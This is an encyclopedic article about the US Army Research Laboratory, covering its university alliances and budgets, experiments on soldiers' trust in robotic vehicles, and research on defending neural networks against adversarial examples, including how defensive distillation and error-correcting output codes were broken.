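# The US Army Research Laboratory and its research on trustworthy autonomy

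## The laboratory and its university alliances

The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) is the Army's only laboratory for fundamental research, the science that precedes equipment design. It has its headquarters in Adelphi, Maryland, and a second large campus at Aberdeen Proving Ground, also in Maryland. Its scientists work on armour, explosives, batteries, quantum sensors, synthetic biology and machines that act with little human direction. In their research on these machines, they have measured how far soldiers trust robotic vehicles, looked for ways to protect machine learning from hostile or unfamiliar data, and developed methods that let people correct and approve what an autonomous system does.

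The Army opened ARL in October 1992, mostly by merging seven older laboratories. One of them, the Ballistic Research Laboratory, had commissioned ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. Another, the Human Engineering Laboratory, had studied since 1951 how soldiers handle their equipment. ARL's later research on people and robots grew out of that work.

ARL has two research arms. The Army Research Directorate does in-house research, and the Army Research Office, which joined ARL in 1998, pays universities and companies to do research the Army wants. In a slide briefing titled *Overview*, Ploskonka (2024) counted 249 American universities and colleges, 50 foreign ones, about 3,600 academics and other professionals, and about 3,200 students in this outside network.

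The commands above ARL have changed more often than the laboratory has. From 2004 ARL reported to a research and engineering command within the Army Materiel Command. In 2019 the Army moved that command to the new Army Futures Command and renamed it the Combat Capabilities Development Command, which has used the abbreviation DEVCOM since 2020. This is why "DEVCOM ARL" appears on the laboratory's papers. In October 2025 the Army closed Futures Command and set up the Transformation and Training Command. Borgeson (2026) reported in *U.S. Army Futures and Concepts Command activated under T2COM* that a new Futures and Concepts Command began work beneath it on 12 February 2026. DEVCOM, which includes ARL, now reports to the Futures and Concepts Command.

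Kimberly Ploskonka, who gave the 2024 briefing, became acting director on 15 June 2026. Her predecessor, Eric Moore, was also acting, so ARL has had no permanent director since September 2025. According to the U.S. Army's *New director takes helm at Army Research Laboratory* (2026), she wants research that supports the Army Transformation Initiative, the Army's current restructuring plan. She also wants fewer bureaucratic hurdles for scientists, closer ties to industry and universities, and a new laboratory strategy. The announcement lists about eight scientific fields under her leadership, but not AI or autonomy. The omission may mean little, since in November 2026 the Army Research Laboratory's website still listed eleven research competencies, including "Humans in Complex Systems" and "Military Information Sciences", and carried a September news item about autonomy for soldiers.

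It is unclear what has become of the essential research programs, ARL's name for flagship programmes that draw on several competencies to meet a stated Army need. Ploskonka's 2024 slides listed ten. The two relevant here are Human-Autonomy Teaming and AI for Maneuver and Mobility, the latter of which dealt with self-driving ground vehicles. The laboratory's 2026 description of itself mentions the competencies but not the programmes. That description is a short mission statement, so the omission is weak evidence that ARL has dropped them, but there is no good evidence that ARL still uses the name.

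### Autonomy, trust and robustness

Autonomy and human-autonomy teaming are recurring terms in ARL's work. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. A truck that finds its own way to a hilltop chosen by a soldier has some autonomy, while one that the soldier steers by remote control has none. Human-autonomy teaming is people and autonomous systems doing a shared task, with each depending on the other's work. For example, the soldier chooses which hilltop the truck should reach and relies on the truck to detect ditches along the way.

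Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. In a hypothetical example, a target-spotting aid is right 90% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night, while a soldier working alone is right 75% of the time in either condition. Over 100 sightings by day and 100 at night, a soldier who accepts every answer from the aid gets 150 of the 200 calls right, and so does a soldier who ignores it. With the same aid, a soldier who follows it by day and relies on unaided judgement at night gets 165 right.

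Calibration is awkward to measure. Given the same numbers, a soldier who rates the aid as 75% reliable at all hours is exactly right about its average reliability, but too wary by day and too trusting at night. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether soldiers' trust in a robot is calibrated just from finding that they trust it, or trust it more after training. They also need to know how reliable the robot was at the moment of the judgement.

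Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or tampered with. The aid's drop from 90% to 60% after dark is a robustness problem. Better engineering might shrink the drop, and calibrated trust limits the damage from what remains, provided people can tell when conditions are bad. They can tell when it is dark, but they may not notice when an enemy has altered an input so subtly that it looks normal.

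### How an alliance works

ARL does much of its research on these subjects through collaborative alliances, which are multi-year consortia of universities and companies. ARL funds the alliances, and its scientists help plan and carry out the research. A US agency's role in outside research depends on the legal instrument it uses. Under a procurement contract, the agency is a customer buying a product or service. Under a grant, it mostly stays out of the work. Federal law reserves cooperative agreements for projects in which the agency expects to take a substantial part.

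Cooperative agreements let ARL's researchers join in the technical work they fund, which they could not do under ordinary contracting procedures. The Army Research Office's *Staff Research Program* (2025) also uses these agreements so that the office's own scientists can take part in collaborative research. In an earlier call for university partners, *DEVCOM ARL HBCU/MI Research Partnerships* (2023), the office said it chose cooperative agreements to allow "maximum interaction" between government and awardee.

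The alliance model dates from the mid-1990s, when ARL's budget was shrinking after the Cold War and the Army wanted digital communications on the battlefield. Private companies had overtaken military laboratories in that technology. John Lyons, ARL's first permanent director, responded with the Federated Laboratory. In January 1996 ARL signed five-year cooperative agreements that created three consortia, for sensors, telecommunications and displays. Industry and universities led the research, and ARL kept it focused on Army problems. At any time, about a fifth of the partners' technical staff worked at ARL, and a similar number of ARL staff worked in the partners' laboratories. The consortia ended in 2001. ARL continued the model with Collaborative Technology Alliances, which aim to move technology into industry, and later Collaborative Research Alliances, which concentrate on academic science.

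ARL scientists help choose an alliance's questions, do some of the work and often co-author the resulting papers, so much of the published evidence comes from people inside the programme. The main regular outside review comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the US government. At ARL's request, its panels of volunteer experts from universities and industry hear from the laboratory's researchers and publish judgements on the scientific and technical quality of the work, but they do not test the systems themselves.

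Six alliances matter most for trustworthy autonomy.

| Alliance | Lead | Dates | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics | General Dynamics | 2010 to about 2020 | Ground robots that perceive, move and work alongside soldiers | Ended |
| Cyber Security | Pennsylvania State University | From 2013 | Theory of attack, defence and deception on Army networks | Money through fiscal 2026; no figure in the 2027 request |
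| Internet of Battlefield Things | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | From 2017 | Networks of sensors and devices that keep working under attack | Original plan allowed for up to ten years |
| STRONG | ARL, with separate awards to many universities | From about 2019 | Teams of humans and software agents that adapt to each other | Seeking partners in November 2023 |
| SARA | ARL, with separate awards to many universities | From about 2020 | Resilient autonomous movement over difficult ground | Seeking partners in November 2023 |
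| ArtIAMAS | University of Maryland | From 2021 | Testing, securing and teaming with groups of autonomous systems | Project website gives no end date |

The two programmes without a lead university work differently from the older consortia. SARA (Scalable, Adaptive, and Resilient Autonomy) runs in yearly "sprints". ARL sets each year's topic based on the previous teams' results and progress in the wider field, and the topics range from off-road driving to tools for testing autonomous systems. STRONG (Strengthening Teamwork for Robust Operations in Novel Groups) has a more contestable premise. Its managers want researchers to treat people as a machine's partners rather than its operators, with each side adjusting to the other. They also want people who know little beforehand about what an agent can do to be able to train or correct it through demonstrations, interventions or ratings, an approach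 called human-guided machine learning. This is demanding because a soldier who does not know what an agent can do is poorly placed to judge how much to trust it.

In the 2023 call, the Army Research Office planned up to five agreements with historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions, each worth $2.02 million over five years. The agreements would add teams to seven ARL programmes, including SARA and STRONG. The first four years were firm and the fifth was optional, so agreements that began in 2024 could run to 2029 if funding continues.

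ArtIAMAS, the Maryland alliance, is the one most directly concerned with assurance. One of its three lines of research aims to produce common datasets, simulation models and engineering processes that others can use to test and verify autonomous systems. The other two cover secure connections between vehicles, and machines that better understand their human partners.

### The money

Forecast International's trade analysis *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning* lists the Army's budget line for collaborative alliances at $58.1 million in fiscal 2024, $57.7 million in 2025 and $29.7 million in the request for 2026. Those figures come from the Army's detailed justification book of June 2025. The official summary of all research accounts, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), lists only the larger account that contains the line, University and Industry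 Research Centers, so the alliance figures still depend on the trade analysis. The larger account fell steeply in 2026, which is consistent with those figures, and the Army has asked for another cut in 2027.

| Army basic research, $ millions | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University and Industry Research Centers | 109.7 | 72.4 | 53.6 |
| Electronic Warfare Basic Research | none | 94.9 | 64.0 |
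| Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance | 5.5 | 5.5 | none |
| AI and Machine Learning Basic Research | 9.9 | 17.0 | none |
| All Army basic research | 491.0 | 525.1 | 396.1 |

According to Forecast International, the alliances' budget line fell by about half in 2026 because the Army moved money into a new project for university alliances within the Electronic Warfare account. The 2026 request for that project is $57.9 million. A transfer alone would have left total funding roughly level, but the old line and the new project together come to $87.6 million, about 50% more than the alliances had in 2025. The whole University and Industry account also shrank by only $37.3 million, less than the new project's request. The new project therefore probably drew on other accounts as well, and may pay for things that the older alliances never did. It is unclear how much of the project's money goes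 to research on autonomy.

The 2027 request looks more like a real reduction, because both accounts fall together, by about 26% and 33%. In its 2025 budget, the Army had planned to spend $124.4 million on University and Industry Research Centers in 2027, according to HigherGov's *University and Industry Research Centers*, a summary by a company that tracks federal spending. The request is 43% of that amount. Army basic research as a whole would lose $129 million, according to the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026), or $158 million counting the $29 million that Congress added for 2026 in a separate law.

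The Cyber Security alliance has the clearest funding record because it has its own budget line. The Army first requested $3.0 million for it for fiscal 2014, in *University and Industry Research Centers* (2013), and HigherGov's *Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance* shows steady funding of about $5 million a year from 2020 to 2026. The plan for 2026 included measures of trustworthiness for complex systems and machine learning that needs less retraining when attacks change. The official table is blank for the alliance in 2027, as it is for the Army's three dedicated AI and machine learning accounts, which together held $68.2 million in 2026. The table does not show whether the Army has ended the work or moved the money elsewhere.

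Applied research, the stage after basic research, shows a similar pattern. An Army project paid universities to work with Army researchers on robotics and on fitting systems to their users. In 2026 the Army began to shift that money to "other innovation initiatives", according to HigherGov's *Soldier Applied Research*. The account that held the project drops from $27.6 million in 2026 to $2.4 million in the 2027 request.

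Some of this is deliberate policy. Chris Manning, the Army's senior official for science and technology, reviewed the whole research programme from April 2025 and separated subjects where the Army must keep or raise its own spending from those where it should draw on commercial work. Manning (2026), in *Reviewing Department of War Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs*, told a Senate subcommittee that autonomy belonged in the commercial group and that the 2027 request showed the full effect of the review. He also warned that underinvesting in basic research now would hold back later innovation, and gave synthetic biology, energetic materials and quantum science as examples of the Army's basic research. He treated autonomy as a single category, though companies have much less reason to study whether a tank crew trusts a self-driving vehicle at the right moments than to build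 one. He did not say who would pay for that research.

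## Measuring soldiers' trust in robotic vehicles

Soldiers need some idea of what a machine is doing to judge when to rely on it. Agent transparency is how much a system shows people of its goals, reasoning and expected outcome. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model with three levels. At Level 1, people see what the agent is doing and plans to do. Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and other ARL researchers then tested the model in a series of experiments.

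Suppose a small robot carrying an infantry squad's equipment stops at the edge of a field. A Level 1 display shows that the robot is planning to go around it. A Level 2 display also shows that the robot has detected soft ground ahead, and a Level 3 display adds that the detour will take four extra minutes. A soldier who knows that the ground froze overnight can see from the Level 2 display that the robot is wrong about the ground, and can send it straight across.

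### Experiments on transparency

*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) described an experiment in which participants directed simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a military base. In each of 24 scenarios, a software agent offered two plans and recommended one. Alerts during the scenario supported the agent's choice 63% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have been wrong in more than a third of cases. Each participant did eight scenarios with Level 1 information, eight with Levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels.

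Participants chose better as the level rose. With Level 2 or Level 3 information, they were less likely to accept bad recommendations (misuse) or reject good ones (disuse). The extra information did not slow them down or add to their workload. This is good evidence about calibration because the researchers knew in every scenario whether the agent was right and could compare that with the participant's choice.

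A follow-up experiment tested the effect of showing participants how uncertain the agent was. Those who saw this information made better choices, mainly because they rejected more of the wrong recommendations, but their ratings of trust in the agent did not rise significantly. Ratings alone would therefore not have shown that participants had become better at judging when to rely on the agent.

Results with other agents were more mixed. In one experiment with a squad robot, participants trusted the robot more when they saw its reasons, but adding predictions with uncertainty information brought no further gain. In a later experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, trust was higher and participants kept track of the situation best when the display included predicted outcomes. Barnes and colleagues reported that in simulated convoy operations, short text explanations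 reduced misuse but superfluous information hurt performance. More transparency is therefore not always better, and the right amount seems to depend on the task.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied what happens when a robot makes mistakes. Their participants watched a simulated squad of soldiers and a robot cross a training course while looking out for targets. The robot was either reliable or sometimes wrong, and its display showed either less or more of its reasoning. Each participant saw all four combinations. Both displays showed the robot's actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome, and the fuller one added the robot's underlying logic.

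Participants rated the robot as less reliable after seeing it make an error, even if it made no more errors. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), these ratings slowly recovered, but participants stayed less sure of their own assessments for the rest of the trials. They also trusted the robot less. Showing more of the robot's reasoning raised trust only when it was collecting or filtering information. Neither the robot's reliability nor its transparency affected how well participants spotted targets, how heavy their workload was or how well they followed the situation.

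Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable, because the error is evidence of how often the robot fails. An explanation can justify a larger drop if it reveals bad reasoning that is likely to recur. A fall in ratings doesn't show whether these participants overreacted, because that depends on how their estimates compared with the robot's real error rate. The participants also observed and evaluated the robot, so the experiment is better evidence of their opinions than of whether they would have relied on it.

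### The live-fire trial at Fort Carson

In 2020 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out robotic combat vehicles, which are uncrewed armed ground vehicles that soldiers control from another vehicle. The control vehicles were modified armoured fighting vehicles with new displays and all-round cameras. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a study of twelve soldiers from one platoon. Four crewed two control vehicles, and eight served as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles. They practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles before the trial.

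Four robotic vehicle crews took part in the live-fire exercise. Trained evaluators timed how quickly each crew engaged its targets and scored each engagement out of 100, with 70 as the qualifying score.

| Crew | Scores in engagements 1 to 7 | Total | Qualifying scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100, 89, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 689 | 7 |
| 4 | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 600 | 6 |
| 6 | 100, 85, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 685 | 7 |
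| 7 | 0, 5, 94, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 299 | 3 |

The paper gives crew 3's total as 684, but the crew's scores add up to 689, which is also consistent with the printed average for the four crews. The crews reached the qualifying score in 23 of 28 engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The soldiers thought poorly of the vehicles. On a scale from 1 to 7, every average rating from the robotic vehicle crews was below 4, the neutral point.

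| How the crews rated the robotic vehicle | Operators | Gunners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The operators also gave the cameras and related systems an average trust score of 25.9 out of 100, while the averages for the other positions were 42.9, 50.6 and 52.3. Individual answers varied widely.

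These averages come from very few people. Brewer and colleagues did not report how many answers they collected, but the averages and spreads for the robotic vehicle are consistent with seven answers from operators and six from gunners. That is more answers than there were soldiers in those jobs, so some soldiers probably completed the questionnaire more than once. If there were seven operator answers, five of them were the lowest possible mark for trustworthiness, and those five could reflect the views of only three or four people.

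In discussions after the exercises, soldiers said they worried about safety and reliability, and the researchers thought a lack of transparency when systems failed might have made them more cautious. The displays had technical faults, and the vehicles had a limited speed in autonomous mode, possibly for safety. Soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training. The gunners also rated the self-driving poorly, though they did not use it. The researchers suggested that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, one crew member's bad experience can shape the trust of another who has no direct evidence.

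The gunnery scores measure what the soldiers and the vehicle achieved together, and the soldiers did much of the work. A crew could score 100 because its gunner was skilled, or because its operator had sensibly taken over the driving. High scores are therefore compatible with low trust in the autonomy, and they do not show that the soldiers distrusted a system that worked.

The researchers also looked for signs of good teamwork in transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up about 6 to 8% of the crews' speech in most runs and about 4% in the run with the lowest score. They make up about 2.7% of ordinary writing and conversation. The researchers suggested that such words could indicate how well a team is functioning, and perhaps how much its members trust one another and the vehicle. Four runs are too few to establish this, and a simpler explanation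 is that crews say less about their targets when they struggle to find them.

### The cadet simulation

The Army Research Laboratory's *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (August 2020) reported a much more positive result from a simulation at the US Military Academy at West Point, in which three-person crews carried out gunnery tasks with a robotic vehicle. The simulator ran the real vehicle's driving and weapons software. Cadets controlled the vehicle's movement and weapon, and Ralph Brewer, the ARL researcher who later led the Fort Carson paper, acted as vehicle commander.

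The announcement opened with the claim that crew members and AI agents had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". It included no trust scores and no explanation of what it would mean for the vehicle's software to trust a cadet. Kristin Schaefer-Lay, another ARL researcher, described a more modest purpose. She said the team had collected questionnaires, behaviour, performance scores, communication and physiological data to identify possible measures of trust. Because the team was still looking for a way to measure trust, the study is weak evidence that trust existed.

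The cadets also had less reason for caution than the soldiers at Fort Carson. A simulated vehicle cannot injure anyone and lacks many of a prototype's mechanical faults. Having an ARL researcher as commander may also have made them less cautious, since Brewer was a retired master sergeant who knew the system. Even if the cadets trusted the simulated vehicle, their trust would be a poor guide to how soldiers would treat a real one.

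### The trust toolkit

ARL's Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit is software that brings together several of these measures. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Trust Toolkit (HAT3) Executive Summary* (Neubauer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a tool for researchers, analysts, and vehicle commanders and commanding officers who want to follow a team's trust in near real time. Its first version had one module for questionnaires and another for communication.

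The questionnaire module has about 40 questionnaires. Some measure a person's general tendency to trust people or technology, and others measure trust in a particular system after the person has used it. The distinction is useful because a soldier who distrusts all new equipment may give even a good robot a low rating. The module also includes questionnaires on stress, team cohesion and simulator sickness.

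The communication module has three tools:

- **Communication flow** shows who is speaking, how often and on which radio network. In a demonstration with simulated data, one crew member accounted for 92% of the traffic on the command network over 23 seconds. A commander who goes quiet during an emergency would show up in the same way.
- **Network analysis** treats people as points and their conversations as lines. It measures how many people each person talks to, how easily messages can reach the rest of the team, and how often messages between others have to pass through one person.
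- **Word categories** shows which kinds of words people use, such as words about emotion or perception. A rise in angry words or swearing might point to a problem with trust or cohesion.

A three-person crew shows how the network measures work. If the driver and gunner speak only to the commander, every message between them goes through the commander, who therefore scores high on betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a person sits on the shortest route between others. If the driver and gunner also talk directly to each other, the commander's score drops to zero, and the crew's clustering, the share of possible triangles that are complete, rises from zero to its maximum. Researchers can't tell from either pattern whether the crew trusts the vehicle. The driver and gunner may go through the commander because procedure requires it, or talk directly because the vehicle has broken down.

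Neubauer and colleagues acknowledged that the measures of communication flow, communication rates, physiology and facial expression had "yet to be fully validated". Validating a measure here means showing that a change in it reliably reflects a change in trust, not just stress or a harder task. The word tool has a more basic problem because it depends on automatic speech transcription, which had low accuracy in earlier ARL experiments. An earlier project with Arizona State University had identified eleven ways to assess communication in such teams, and ARL's *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips* (2021) also left validation to future research.

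The toolkit's questionnaire display shows high trust in green, medium trust in yellow or orange, and low trust in red. A commander who sees green could easily conclude that all is well, even if the crew is relying on a robot that is about to fail. The developers recognised this problem and planned a module to advise when trust is too high or too low. They suggested that green might then mean appropriate trust, and red too much or too little. The software would need data on the robot's reliability to make this change, but data on the autonomous system's performance were still among the planned additions.

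### What trust ratings leave out

Trust ratings are hard to interpret, even before they are compared with a robot's performance. Marble (2020) pointed out that much research confuses trust with perceived reliability, and that workload, situational awareness and learning also affect people's ratings. Trust is an internal state, so researchers can only infer it from what people say and do.

In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used trust questionnaire with twelve questions, five about distrust and seven about trust. Researchers usually reverse the distrust scores and add everything together, which assumes that distrust is the absence of trust. But in 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six ARL studies, the answers fell into two related but distinct groups, so someone can trust a system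 in most respects and still be wary of it.

The distinction affected the results of one of those studies, in which 20 people worked with an agent that classified people in a simulated scene as threats or non-threats. With the combined score, trust was significantly lower when participants had to fill in the agent's missing reasoning than when the agent displayed what it had learned from their input. With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant and distrust did not change significantly. The result is tentative, but it matters for programmes such as the STRONG alliance, in which soldiers would train and correct agents, because people who help to teach a machine may notice more of its mistakes.

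Wright and colleagues also found that people who trusted the agent more tended to think it made fewer errors. This comparison still relies on the participants' opinion of the agent's reliability. If they misjudged how often it failed, their trust could be misplaced even if it matched their estimates perfectly.

The Fort Carson trial has the same gap, because Brewer and colleagues did not report how often the self-driving worked. Operators who rated a robotic vehicle 1.57 out of 7 and drove it by hand would be showing good judgement if it could complete a route without help on only three attempts out of ten. If it could complete 19 out of 20, they would be doing work that they could usually leave to the machine. The trial's results fit either case, though given the faults that Brewer and colleagues described, low trust may well have been correct.

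To measure calibration, researchers would have to record when soldiers relied on the autonomy and whether it succeeded. They would also need to ask soldiers for predictions they can check, such as how many of the next ten routes the vehicle will finish, because a rating of 1.57 does not correspond to any particular success rate. When a soldier takes over, though, nobody finds out whether the vehicle would have succeeded. Researchers could estimate this by running the software over the same route again, on a test range or in simulation. The base-defence experiment avoided this problem because the researchers had decided in advance which plan was right.

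### Adoption or safety

Research on trust can help an army avoid relying on bad machines, or help it persuade soldiers to use the machines it has bought. Some of ARL's language suggests the second purpose. Brewer and colleagues warned that soldiers would leave equipment "in the box" if they thought it unsafe, and called the soldiers' trust "less than optimal" without establishing the optimal level. Neubauer and colleagues hoped their research would lead to "trust-enhancing interventions".

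ARL says it wants appropriate trust, which should serve both purposes. Barnes and colleagues used Lee and See's 2004 definition of appropriate trust as reliance that keeps both misuse and disuse low. Schaefer-Lay said the cadet data would help to "calibrate team trust and cohesion in order to ultimately improve team effectiveness". Besides persuading soldiers, the toolkit's developers considered changing how the autonomous system behaves and building assurances into its algorithms.

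The transparency experiments support this answer, since some of them helped people reject bad advice. The field research supports it less well because, without data on a robot's reliability, researchers can identify soldiers who are reluctant to use the robot but not those who trust it too much. Researchers who measure only reluctance will tend to treat more trust as progress, whatever the programme's stated aim. However, Brewer and colleagues put better reliability and safety first among the changes they expected to increase trust, ahead of training and experience.

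A National Academies panel that visited Aberdeen in November 2022 described ARL's work on teams of people and machines as "clearly in the lead, nationally if not internationally" in the *2022 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2024). The panel also praised the laboratory's measures of team cohesion, its simulator for crews of several vehicles, and two systems for replaying and analysing a team's behaviour.

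The panel criticised some presenters in the same group for using statistical tests that did not suit their type of data. It also doubted that the group had enough expertise in statistics and research design to make full use of its facilities. The panel did not identify the studies, so it is unclear whether the criticism applies to the trust research. However, trust studies often rely on small groups and repeated answers from the same people, and both are easy to analyse badly.

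The National Academies panel also wanted more research under realistic conditions, but it directed this criticism mainly at neighbouring groups that study human behaviour, brain activity and machines that learn from people. It commended the teaming group for using field teams to move its methods out of the laboratory, and encouraged it to work more with experienced operators. More realistic trust studies are harder to control. At Fort Carson, the soldiers faced real vehicles and live ammunition, but the researchers had much less control over the machines than in the simulator.

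## Protecting machine learning from hostile and unfamiliar data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model misread it. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) shows two nearly identical photographs of a car. A neural network labelled one a car and the other a cat.

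A network that classifies pictures turns thousands of pixel values into a score for each category and picks the category with the highest score. Small random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out. An attacker works out which small changes push the scores in the direction they want and makes many of them at once. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the network, because a picture altered to fool one network often fools another trained for the same task.

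According to the U.S. Army's *Army scientists train machine learning models to wrangle dirty data* (2020), future combat vehicles will use classifiers to interpret images from their sensors. A printed patch on a tank could make a classifier mistake the tank for a lorry, and the opposite error could lead it to identify a lorry as a target. Unfamiliar data can cause the same mistakes even without an enemy. A network trained only on tanks and lorries has to label a fire engine as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence.

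ARL researchers and their partners have tried to make neural networks harder to fool and to detect inputs that a network is likely to get wrong.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University proposed defensive distillation in 2015 with Ananthram Swami of ARL and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin. ARL funded the work through its Cyber Security alliance.

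The method changes how a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. With raw scores z₁ to z_K for K categories, the probability of category i is

e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together. With two categories and scores of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, and about 0.525 and 0.475 at a temperature of 20. Distillation then has four steps:

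1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but at a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training pictures and keep its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when using the second network.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the network from fitting its training pictures too closely, so that small changes to a picture would have less effect on the network's answer.

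The researchers tested distillation on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They took 100 pictures from each collection and tried to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong categories, for 900 attempts per collection. Distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on photographs. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

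All these figures came from tests against one attack, which several of the same researchers had designed earlier. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might succeed, though they thought distillation would probably help against those too. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted a second known attack.

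That same month, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, broke defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and got the wrong answer they wanted on 96.4% of digits by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time on distilled networks. Distillation had made attacks only slightly harder, as one of the new attacks had to change an average of 19 pixels to make a distilled network misread a digit as a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 16 for an unprotected network.

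The reason is the change in temperature after training. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has to produce raw scores about 100 times larger than one trained at 1 to reach the same confidence. If its scores for two categories are 400 and 200 and the temperature then drops to 1, the less likely category gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Most attacks work by measuring how the output responds to a tiny change in the picture. On a distilled network the measured response was usually zero, so it gave attackers no guide to altering the picture. Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation reduced these responses by a factor of up to 10³⁰. The reduction came mostly from rounding, not from the lower sensitivity they had inferred.

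Carlini and Wagner also bypassed the defence without measuring the distilled network. They made adversarial examples on an unprotected network, chose ones that it misclassified with high confidence, and found that the distilled network misclassified them too.

A failed attack puts only an upper limit on a network's robustness, which a better attack can later lower. This is a serious problem for an army, because an enemy can study a defence before choosing how to attack it. Carlini and Wagner therefore advised designers to test a defence directly with a powerful attack, and to show that examples made to fool an unprotected network do not also fool the protected one.

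### The Army's 2020 announcement

ARL ran into the same problem again with a training method the Army announced in January 2020. The Army said that models trained this way performed "two to eight times better" under attack. The method came from *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019). Verma and Swami both worked at ARL, and Swami had also worked on distillation.

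Verma and Swami's method changes the labels. A standard label for one of ten categories is a row of ten digits with a single 1, so any two labels differ in only two places. Verma and Swami used longer codes made of 1s and −1s. Any two of their 16-digit codes differ in eight places, so a network can get three digits wrong and its output will still be closest to the right code. They also split the digits among separate networks to make one change to a picture less likely to flip several digits at once.

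On colour photographs under a standard strong attack, their networks were 51.5% to 60.1% accurate, depending on the length of the code. A well-known rival method was 47.0% accurate and an unprotected network 7.0%. The best result was about 1.3 times the rival's and more than eight times the unprotected network's. The announcement also gave multiples, but did not specify which comparisons they were based on.

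Verma and Swami knew about the flaw that had made distillation fail and argued that their method did not share it. As they allowed the attacker larger changes, accuracy fell towards zero, which suggested that the attack was working properly. But in February 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recent defences, including this one, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. According to *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023), a network that had scored 57.4% fell below 5% accuracy under the same limit on the attacker's changes. The last steps of the network's calculation were numerically unstable and hid the information that ordinary attacks need. Tramèr and colleagues skipped those steps and attacked the digits of the code directly.

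By then most researchers had accepted that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that defence. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that hardly any defences had faced one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Most of the thirteen broken defences had passed such a test, but the attack was often borrowed from earlier work and poorly suited to the new defence. The researchers concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. They did not claim that the underlying ideas were worthless, and the 2023 paper presented an improved version of the output codes.

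### Attribution-based confidence

Even if a network can't resist every hostile input, it may be possible to flag the answers that a person should check. The probabilities that networks normally produce are a poor guide, because they are often high for wrong answers. Researchers from SRI International (a non-profit research institute), ARL and two universities proposed an alternative, which Intelligence Community News linked to the Internet of Battlefield Things alliance in *Army Research Lab, industry partners develop AI, machine learning metrics*. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the features that led to a decision and checks whether the answer stays the same.

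An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributed to the model's answer. The software then makes many copies of the picture and resets some pixels in each, usually to black. It picks each pixel with a probability proportional to the size of its attribution divided by its value, which approximates how sensitive the answer is to that pixel. Confidence is the share of copies that get the same answer as the original. If the model labels a picture "truck" and gives 920 of 1,000 altered copies the same label, the confidence is 0.92.

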